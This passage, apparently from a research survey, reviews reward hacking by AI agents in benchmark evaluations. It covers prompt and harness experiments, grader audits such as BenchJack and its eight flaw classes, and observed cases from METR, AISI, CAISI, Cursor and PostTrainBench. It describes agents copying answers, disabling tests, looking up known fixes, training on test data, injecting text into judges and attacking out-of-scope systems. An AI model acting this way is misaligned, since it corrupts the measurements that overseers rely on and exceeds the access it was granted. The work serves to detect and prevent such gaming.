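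The prompt had a clearer effect on what agents wrote. In matched runs where an agent hacked under both prompts, it explicitly questioned its method's validity in 9.7% of cases with the basic prompt and 26.5% with the stricter one, but still submitted the work. Asking agents to label every experiment as valid or invalid didn't reduce hacking. Among runs that logged an experiment, agents hacked in 55.6% without this requirement and 56.3% with it.

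Other studies found much larger effects. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. The strictest version told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test and not to tailor its code to pass. Phan and colleagues added a short reminder to their tasks, with these average scores:

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
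|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

An instruction probably works better when the agent can easily tell what it forbids. "Don't cheat!" in an interview plainly covers reading another candidate's answer, but a model that exploits duplicated rows can look like ordinary machine learning. Unclear instructions don't explain every case, though, because in 404 of the 681 runs that both original judges called hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in writing.

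The stated purpose of a task can also affect how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess evaluation from Goodhart Labs in which agents could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt said the aim was to measure the agents' ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. When the researchers changed the stated aim to measuring chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop is too large to be luck.

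Suspecting a test did not seem to make agents behave better. In the main tasks, agents cheated in 74.6% of runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating, because an agent has to find the bait before it can take it, and finding it is also a good reason to become suspicious.

### Training, harness and selection

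Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful results, so it could plausibly teach the model to exploit the grader. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the grader in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The gap is large, but the two models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. V3, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained on examples, which may have discouraged hacking. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. The rates for each type of task are less trustworthy. With ten instances of six steps each, the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7% (one exploit in 60 steps), yet the published rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

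The harness can affect how often an agent cheats as much as the model does. Phan and colleagues moved six models from their providers' own harnesses to a general one called Terminus-2. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51.7% and 49.2%). Prasad and colleagues found no clear effect when they moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different harness. A hacking rate, like a leaderboard score, therefore describes a particular combination of model and harness.

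*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) found that selecting the highest-scoring agents over many generations produced agents that hacked less, even though agents may hack to raise their scores. Over eight days, an AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's harness. The system accepted a rewrite only if it raised the average score on a set of research tasks, and it accepted seven.

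The researchers then tested for hacking on a kind of task they had not used in the selection. Agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and could see how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers put the finished kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked on 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the best agent at step 47 on 39%, and the final agent, accepted at step 85, on 32%. An agent that engineers at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had built by hand also hacked on 39%.

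The selection score came from hidden data, so a trick that raised only the visible score would not have helped an agent survive, which helps explain the result. Every coding prompt in the final harness also includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the model's score and that it should prefer methods that generalise. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection on a well-protected score need not encourage hacking, but it is not evidence about selection on a score that agents can see.

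The sample is also small. The three rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, all from one line of agents. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the combinations are independent, but they probably aren't, because some may share a kernel. The final agent's advantage over the hand-built one is only three combinations. Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know which rewrites caused the decline.

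### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Each study counts something different:

| Study | What counts as a hack | What decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | The tests | 1% to 76% for GPT-5, depending on the tasks |
| Prasad and colleagues | A submission that uses the leak or shows the resulting score gap | Two judging models | 20.8% to 76.1% by model |
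| Thaman | An action that breaks one of the rules | Rules applied to logs | 0% to 13.9% by model |
| Phan and colleagues | A predefined cheating action, often reading an answer | A judging model or classifier | 11.2% to 77.9% by model |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted file or bug at least once in three games | A program | 8.5% to 28.5% by model |
| Srikanth and colleagues | A speedup that doesn't carry over to a training program | A comparison of speedups | 32% to 55% by agent |

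Counting hacks per set of games instead of per game can raise the rate considerably. An agent with an independent 10% chance of hacking in each game has a 27% chance of hacking at least once in three games. Including runs where the agent barely tries can lower the rate. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in the study by Prasad and colleagues, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%. The overall scores from Phan and colleagues aren't purely rates of cheating, because one of their ten categories measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion.

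Four models appear in two of the studies, and no simple conversion would reconcile their results:

| Model | Prasad and colleagues | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

Kimi looks by far the most honest in the first column, but in the second it hacks about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even within one study, how often a model hacks depends on the type of hack. Roth and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 read its opponent's prompt in 60% of runs but opened the solution file in only 10%.

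Researchers may also disagree about whether an act is a hack. One of the scoring scripts used by Srikanth and colleagues failed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent's code includes a patch for this, which Srikanth and colleagues describe as a repair. Thaman classifies rewriting a scoring script as tampering unless it is done for a purpose other than changing the measurement, and a rule based only on file changes might not make that distinction.

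Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, since the tasks and the definition stay the same. The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% after hardening is therefore more informative than the gap between 6.5% and 57.1%.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary evaluations

The chance that an agent hacks an ordinary task depends on three things:

P(hack) = P(a loophole exists) × P(the agent finds it) × P(the agent uses it)

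Planting a shortcut in a task guarantees that the task has a loophole, and usually makes the agent more likely to exploit it than a loophole in an ordinary benchmark. Suppose an agent hacks 57% of tasks with a planted shortcut. If 5% of an ordinary benchmark's tasks had loopholes, and these were as tempting and easy to find as the planted ones, the agent would hack about 3% of the benchmark's tasks. Estimating the share of tasks with loopholes requires an audit of the benchmark's graders.

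Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models, partly because they discovered fewer of the clues and partly because they were less likely to cheat after finding one. An agent can therefore have a low cheating rate because it is bad at exploring its surroundings, and that rate may rise as the agent improves.

These experiments may also give agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because several of the graders that Phan and colleagues built appear fair but reject all honest work. In a task to count jigsaw pieces, the checker rejects the correct count and accepts only a planted eight-digit number. The checker for protein designs accepts only the planted sequences. An ordinary grader usually gives honest work some credit, which should make cheating less attractive. Phan and colleagues name tool permissions and grader behaviour as influences on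 cheating, but they didn't vary either one separately, so the size of these effects is unknown.

Researchers also tend to choose tasks that produce hacking. Prasad and colleagues first tried an existing set-up called autoresearch, in which agents improve the training of a small language model. None of five agents cheated, even after the researchers set unrealistic targets and told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In another existing benchmark, where agents fine-tune a small model, agents did not cheat in any of four runs with the original rules. After the researchers removed the rules against specific cheats, agents cheated in four of five runs. The researchers then designed the tasks behind the 57.1% figure. Designing tasks this way is a sensible way to get enough hacks for testing countermeasures, but it makes the rate a poor estimate of how often agents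 hack in general.

These experiments can also understate how much a model hacks. Developers may train their models to avoid familiar kinds of planted exploits without preventing other hacks. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate was 0% on Thaman's standard tasks and 1.2% on the harder ones. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

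## Audits of benchmark graders

An audit of a grader tests whether a system that does none of the intended work could still get a high score. It can show that a loophole exists, but not how often agents would find and use it unprompted, because the auditor is deliberately looking for loopholes. Some audits also check whether the grader rejects correct work.

### Task validity and outcome validity

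Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions for a trustworthy score. A benchmark has task validity if agents can complete its tasks when and only when they have the ability it is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an agent when and only when the agent has completed the task. An answer key in the agent's folder breaks task validity because an agent without the ability can finish the task, while a test suite that misses a bug breaks outcome validity.

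Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks and adds a third part on how benchmark builders report results. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effects, mostly in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
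|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | 38% too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | about 31% too high |
| WebArena, web navigation | Text matching is loose, and nobody had validated the judging model | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
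| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28% too low |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 38% on τ-bench is the score of an agent that does nothing, which is more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An ordinary agent's score isn't inflated by that much, since a good agent would also refuse the impossible requests. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking programs produced by a real system, which Kang identifies as Sakana AI's. The OSWorld figure may be an overestimate. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, or 28%, but the error would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

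Even a small grading fault can change many ranks on a crowded leaderboard. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. Zhu and colleagues cite a study which found that agents could pass 5.2% of these tasks with incorrect patches, and that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The checklist recommends that builders write a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and investigate odd patterns in trial runs. For example, repeated failure on easy tasks may mean the tasks are impossible, and success only on hard tasks may mean there is a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench this way, after agents consistently passed one type of attack. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

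Some newer benchmark papers include a self-assessment against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) isolates the agent from the test set, has a separate agent compute the scores, and reports the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. Such self-assessments are useful to readers, but they are likely to miss whatever the builders overlooked.

### BenchJack

A reviewer who works through a checklist by hand has to repeat the work for every new benchmark and every revision. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, automated this work and published exploits for eight benchmarks in April 2026. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the exploits scored about 100% on six benchmarks, 98% on the general-assistant test GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

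In May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, described the group's auditing tool, BenchJack, and its results on ten benchmarks. (They are not the group behind RSI-Forge.) BenchJack directs a coding agent, in this study Anthropic's Claude Code, through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists its tasks, finds the scoring functions, and maps every point where something an agent controls reaches the grader.
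2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, with help from conventional code-scanning tools. It records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes an exploit, runs it, examines the tasks where it failed and tries again, aiming for the highest score without doing any of the work.

The third stage makes the audit more convincing than a list of suspected flaws because it produces a score, which is easy to check. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point, use a standard or minimal agent, and leave the benchmark's code unchanged until the evaluation starts. It may rely only on what a model could see and do during a real run.

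The table shows the share of tasks that BenchJack could hack before and after another coding agent tried to repair the benchmark.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Original | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | very long programming tasks | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | coding with supplied skills | 90% | 90% |
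| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixes | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | longer software changes | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | several kinds of task | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | desktop tasks | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | web navigation | 100% | 6% |

Some of these exploits did things an ordinary agent could not. WebArena uses a language model to judge some answers, and the exploit replaced both that judge and the agent with a program that always gave the desired reply. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded the original Kaggle data to recover the hidden labels, although BenchJack's instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. An agent with internet access could do the same, so the weakness is real, but organisers could catch it by checking for the download.

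BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in total. The working exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so the rest are a coding agent's unconfirmed findings and may include false alarms. The total is also a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to hack. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark does more damage than dozens that each affect a single task.

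### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from earlier cases of reward hacking. They also wrote 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders, from which most of these remedies come:

| Class | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and grader share files, a container or a process, so the agent can alter what the grader reads or runs | Grade in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's work |
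| Answers shipped with the task | The agent can reach the reference answers in local files or online | Keep answers off the agent's machine and limit internet access |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as code, with the grader's own privileges | Treat the text as data and check it against a fixed format |
| Instructions to the judge | A judging model reads the agent's answer as part of its own instructions | Mark where the answer begins and ends, and cross-check verdicts with fixed rules |
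| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any response that contains the expected words | Require exact or near-exact matches for short answers, and test the matcher on wrong ones |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some paths through the code skip a check or treat an error as a pass | Run an agent that returns nothing, and investigate every task it passes |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader believes a test log or score file that the agent could have written | Recompute the result outside the agent's environment |
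| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or network access that the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task needs |

The classes overlap, and exploits often combine them. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make the other flaws worse. The exploits in the audit relied most often on isolation failures and on trust in the agent's output, because these flaws can be exploited on every task without knowing anything about it. METR's o3 example, in which the agent found the correct answer in the grader's memory, was also an isolation failure.

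Gaps in the scoring logic include validators that check form but not content. One validator the group examined checked that the last message came from the agent but ignored its content. In a subtler case, MLE-bench's grader recorded no score when an unusual submission caused an error during scoring, and later code did not count the missing score as a failure.

### What "fully patched" means

The first round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half only on SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena.

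Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader read results produced outside the agent's reach, under a different user or in a different process or container. FrontierSWE runs the agent and then the grader in the same environment. Its repairs deleted suspicious files and looked for a trustworthy copy of the programming language, but an agent with full control of that environment could prepare for both. Lists of forbidden file names and limits on file size failed in a similar way on other benchmarks. To secure these benchmarks, builders would have to move the grader out of the agent's reach.

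Wang and colleagues continued with up to three rounds of repair and renewed attack on the four benchmarks where the first repair had worked. The share of hackable tasks started near 100% on three of them and at a third on AgentBench, and it fell below 10% on all four. It reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which they describe as fully patched. They had chosen these four benchmarks for their sounder designs, so the result is weak evidence about the other six.

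A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but BenchJack can miss things. Its first exploit for AgentBench hacked only the 300 database tasks. After the repair, its new exploit hacked 135 tasks in a different part of the benchmark, using a weakness that seems to have been there all along. The group's exploit for OSWorld covered 73% of the benchmark in April and 100% in May, so someone who had closed only the loopholes known in April could have declared it secure too early.

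The attacker and the repairer also used the same coding agent, so they may miss the same flaws. An attack by a different model, or by people rewarded for success, would be a stronger test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BenchJack depends on the ability of the agent behind it, so a benchmark that withstands its attacks today may still be vulnerable to next year's agents.

A repair can also reduce hacking by making a task harder to pass honestly. One OSWorld repair gives an automatic zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine. This prevents hacking, but an agent that does the task honestly also scores zero. Another repair requires the agent to take several other actions before declaring a task impossible, so an agent that recognises the problem and reports it immediately now fails. Unlike Thaman's hardening experiment, the Berkeley results include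 only hacking rates, so they don't measure how much the repairs lower honest agents' scores.

### Graders that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems in that benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

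In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to recognise type annotations in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

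Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that flawed tests accept wrong solutions, but it found that flawed tests reject correct ones. It was unlikely to find many tests that were too lenient, because it looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. For the same reason, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no agent could pass them and all the others were sound, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, so there would have been little room left to measure progress.

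Tests that reject correct solutions can favor an agent that has seen the original fix during training, because it knows which names the tests expect. If the rejections were random, they would lower every agent's score by about the same proportion and mostly preserve the ranking. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of the later version that contained the fix. When OpenAI probed three models from different developers, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. A higher score on problems with unfair tests may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

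OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then also audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Coding agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

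This audit looked for errors that would let bad work pass as well as errors that would fail good work. It found overly strict tests, missing or misleading instructions, and tests so thin that incomplete work could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. This difference suggests that automated audits may be worse than human ones at noticing what a test fails to check.

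Agents can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. The agents' review judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves only 531 others, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks judged broken. Thin tests may have accepted incomplete work on some of these, and on others the model may have guessed unstated requirements correctly or remembered solutions from training.

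The Berkeley audit and OpenAI's audit reached very different conclusions about SWE-bench Pro. After one repair, the benchmark was much harder to hack than SWE-bench Verified because the final scoring ran outside the agent's container. Moving the scoring does not fix task descriptions that omit a requirement, so builders need to check for both hackable scoring and incomplete descriptions.

### Could a hackable benchmark still have accurate scores?

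When Anon84 (2026) posted *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, by Wang and colleagues at Berkeley, on Hacker News, one reader objected that it showed how people could game benchmarks in theory, not that anyone was doing so. Wang and colleagues accept much of this objection. They don't show that frontier models use the paper's exploits in ordinary evaluations, and they say models might find some of them hard to create.

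A developer can also screen for hacks before publishing a score. Another commenter, who claimed to work at OpenAI, wrote that the company closes known loopholes and reads outputs to catch new ones. An anonymous comment is weak evidence of what a company does, but such screening could make a score accurate even on a hackable benchmark.

Most of BenchJack's exploits work on nearly every task, so an agent that always used one would score close to 100%. A model that scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro therefore did not use such an exploit on every task, though it may have exploited the grader on some.

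This possibility is why the audit still matters. Suppose two agents score 70% and 75% on a benchmark with a general exploit. The second may be better, or it may have used the exploit to pass an extra 5% of the tasks. Nobody can tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to read the runs. Wang and colleagues answer the objection by citing models that have hacked real evaluations without prompting, and the experiments with planted shortcuts make it plausible that other models would too.

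The objection also doesn't apply to faults that affect honest work. An agent can get credit for a wrong patch because the tests miss a bug, or no credit for a correct patch because a test requires a name the task didn't specify. The wrong positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were errors in published results that occurred without any exploit.

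## Gaming observed in real evaluations

An audit shows that agents could hack a grader, but evaluators can only learn whether they do so by reading the logs of ordinary runs, where nobody planted a shortcut. METR published an early report on such runs in June 2025, and most of its examples came from OpenAI's o3.

### o3 in 2025

On HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 did so in every run. METR tested an earlier version of o3 but saw similar results with the released one.

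METR suspects that being able to read the scoring function on RE-Bench also led o3 to think of bypassing it. RE-Bench and HCAST differ in difficulty and harness, and METR also searched them for hacks in different ways. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found a hack. Reading the runs turned up far more hacks than the scores had, because many attempted hacks had failed. HCAST caps scores at 1, so a high score there isn't suspicious. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag HCAST runs and reviewed only the flagged runs by hand. The closer reading on RE-Bench may therefore explain part of the factor of 43, though probably not most of it.

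METR found some cases hard to classify. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as hacking because it thought training had probably taught the model to look for such files. It left out another task, where models used forbidden operations, because it couldn't tell whether they were breaking the rule deliberately or had forgotten it.

o3 could often recognise its own hacks. METR showed it the plan to return the grader's own answer and asked whether this matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

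### Clearer instructions and a threat

One RE-Bench task asks the model to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. METR also tried to stop the hacking on this task by adding a sentence to the prompt. It tested four sentences with 20 runs each and counted how often o3's first reply described a plan to hack. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs.

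BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication that a course participant carried out on the same task in December 2025. The trained model's weights had to stay close to those of a reference model, so the obvious hack was to copy the reference and skip the training. With the original prompt, o3 hacked in all ten runs, as judged by GPT-5. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own didn't help. When the participant instead added the sentence "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification," o3 hacked in three of ten runs.

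If the line had no effect, a difference this large would occur in only about 3 of every 1,000 such experiments. But the study tested one model on one task and used a single judge. The warning could also have made some hacks harder for the judge to recognise, although the logs of the honest runs showed real attempts to speed up training. The participant suspects that the threat led o3 to treat the rules as enforced. METR mentioned no consequence in its plain requests not to cheat, which may be why those requests failed on the same task.

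### Two government institutes

By 2026, government evaluators were reporting the same behaviour in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry out cyberattacks in simulated environments. An agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, and the rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as a prohibited or out-of-scope action that reaches the goal by a shortcut. The definition does not address whether the model meant to deceive.

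All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If every model had about 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The difference between the first and last models is then probably real, but the differences between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance.

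Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the flag. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and the agent attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The Decoder also mentions a more serious case, in which OpenAI models working on a benchmark attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

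The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating that had worked. Several language models reviewed each log and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report how many logs contained a pass that came from cheating:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
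|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | Finding flags and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | Disabling checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | Crashing the server instead of using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

All four figures are lower bounds. The average on Cybench is low, but the results differed between models. CAISI found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the other models.

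The CVE-Bench figure depends on how cheating is defined. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the old instructions didn't tell agents that they had to use the specified vulnerability, so an agent that crashed the server may have broken no stated rule. CAISI still counts this as cheating because the result doesn't measure the intended skill. It has since added the missing rule. It also relaxed a ban on looking up further information, because a human researcher would reasonably download the target's source code.

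### Looking up the fix

The bugs in the SWE-bench benchmarks come from public software projects whose developers fixed them long ago, so the fixes are on the internet and sometimes in the project's history on the agent's machine.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered that one of its models was gaming SWE-bench Pro. Over one weekend of training, the model's score improved by 20% and reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They found that it had been searching the project's history for the commit that fixed each bug.

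After the team removed the later commit history, agents looked for the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried package registries and web archives, sometimes without success. Blocking the whole internet would have prevented this, but some benchmarks require agents to download files, and looking things up is a normal part of programming. In one run, an agent solving a graphics task found a program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it, which Adams and colleagues decline to call cheating.

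The best estimate of how much such lookups inflate scores comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent read all 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. The auditing agent concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Retrieving the fix could also explain how agents can pass tasks whose tests require names the task doesn't state, since the published fix contains those names.

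Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that deleted the project history before the agent started, restored it for scoring, and blocked internet access except to package registries. Cursor did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. The table shows all three models at their highest effort setting, where they have one, with their ranks among 18 configurations in brackets.

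| Model | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 | 0.3 | 76.3% (15) | 76.1% (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 91.2% (1) | 82.0% (1) |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 | 79.2% (9) | 71.6% (18) |

Closing the loopholes did not change the leader, but Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 rose to eighth with almost the same score.

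Cursor is ranking its own model, Composer 2.5. The result is more believable because it counts against that model, and Jain no longer treats Composer's standard SWE-bench Pro score as reliable. But Cursor also has its own benchmark, built from private code, so it benefits if readers lose trust in public ones.

The stricter harness also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so some of the drop may have causes other than hacking. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect is small, at least for that model. Jain adds that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents attempted more hacks when told to keep working without stopping.

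### Training on the test

Agents that train models can cheat by putting the test questions into the training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data or submitting a different model. A judging model read each run's code, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

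The judge raised 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the leaderboard with 23.2%, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training scripts as "synthetic" examples, and once changed only the function names, by adding a suffix. After its own training repeatedly failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model that another company had trained.

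Other cases look more like errors. One benchmark's evaluation questions are stored online in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them by mistake. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. Errors like these inflate a score as much as deliberate copying does, so the rule has to cover them, but they are weaker evidence of an agent's willingness to cheat.

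In long runs, an agent may also lose track of a rule. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Around hour seven, after several training attempts had failed, it generated such data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context.

### Whether better agents hack more

Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking in their results, since the top agent also broke the rules most often. The pattern is weaker across their full leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, 1.6 points behind, and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which ranked fifteenth and seventeenth, both broke the rules.

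Jain found a clear increase in gaming from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, but the drops for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual were between 1.1 and 3.8 points and showed no sign of growing from one version to the next. AISI found no trend with capability and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. That explanation fits all three sets of results best. More capable agents can probably find more loopholes, but whether they use them seems to depend on the developer.

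### When the submitter cheats

The people who submit an agent can also inflate its score. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks with a public leaderboard, "cheating" means that a submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about the tasks, while "reward hacking" means that the agent exploited a loophole on its own. A run with reward hacking scores 0, while cheating gets the whole submission removed.

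Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes several cases. OpenBlock lengthened the time limits for its agent, OB-1, and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. It resubmitted with the correct limits and again took first place, so the longer limits hadn't decided the ranking. OpenBlock later stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. The organisers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and the company apologised. Another company, QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, which it claims was an accident.

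In a fourth case, the two categories can be hard to separate. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench treated this as reward hacking and changed the scores for those runs to 0. The original scores were wrong whether the model or the harness caused the download.

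Terminal-Bench now requires full logs of all passing runs and has a judging agent read them. This is enough to correct the scores, because a failed hack doesn't raise the score. The logs can't be used to measure how often agents try to hack, because they don't have to include failing runs.

### How a hacked run should count

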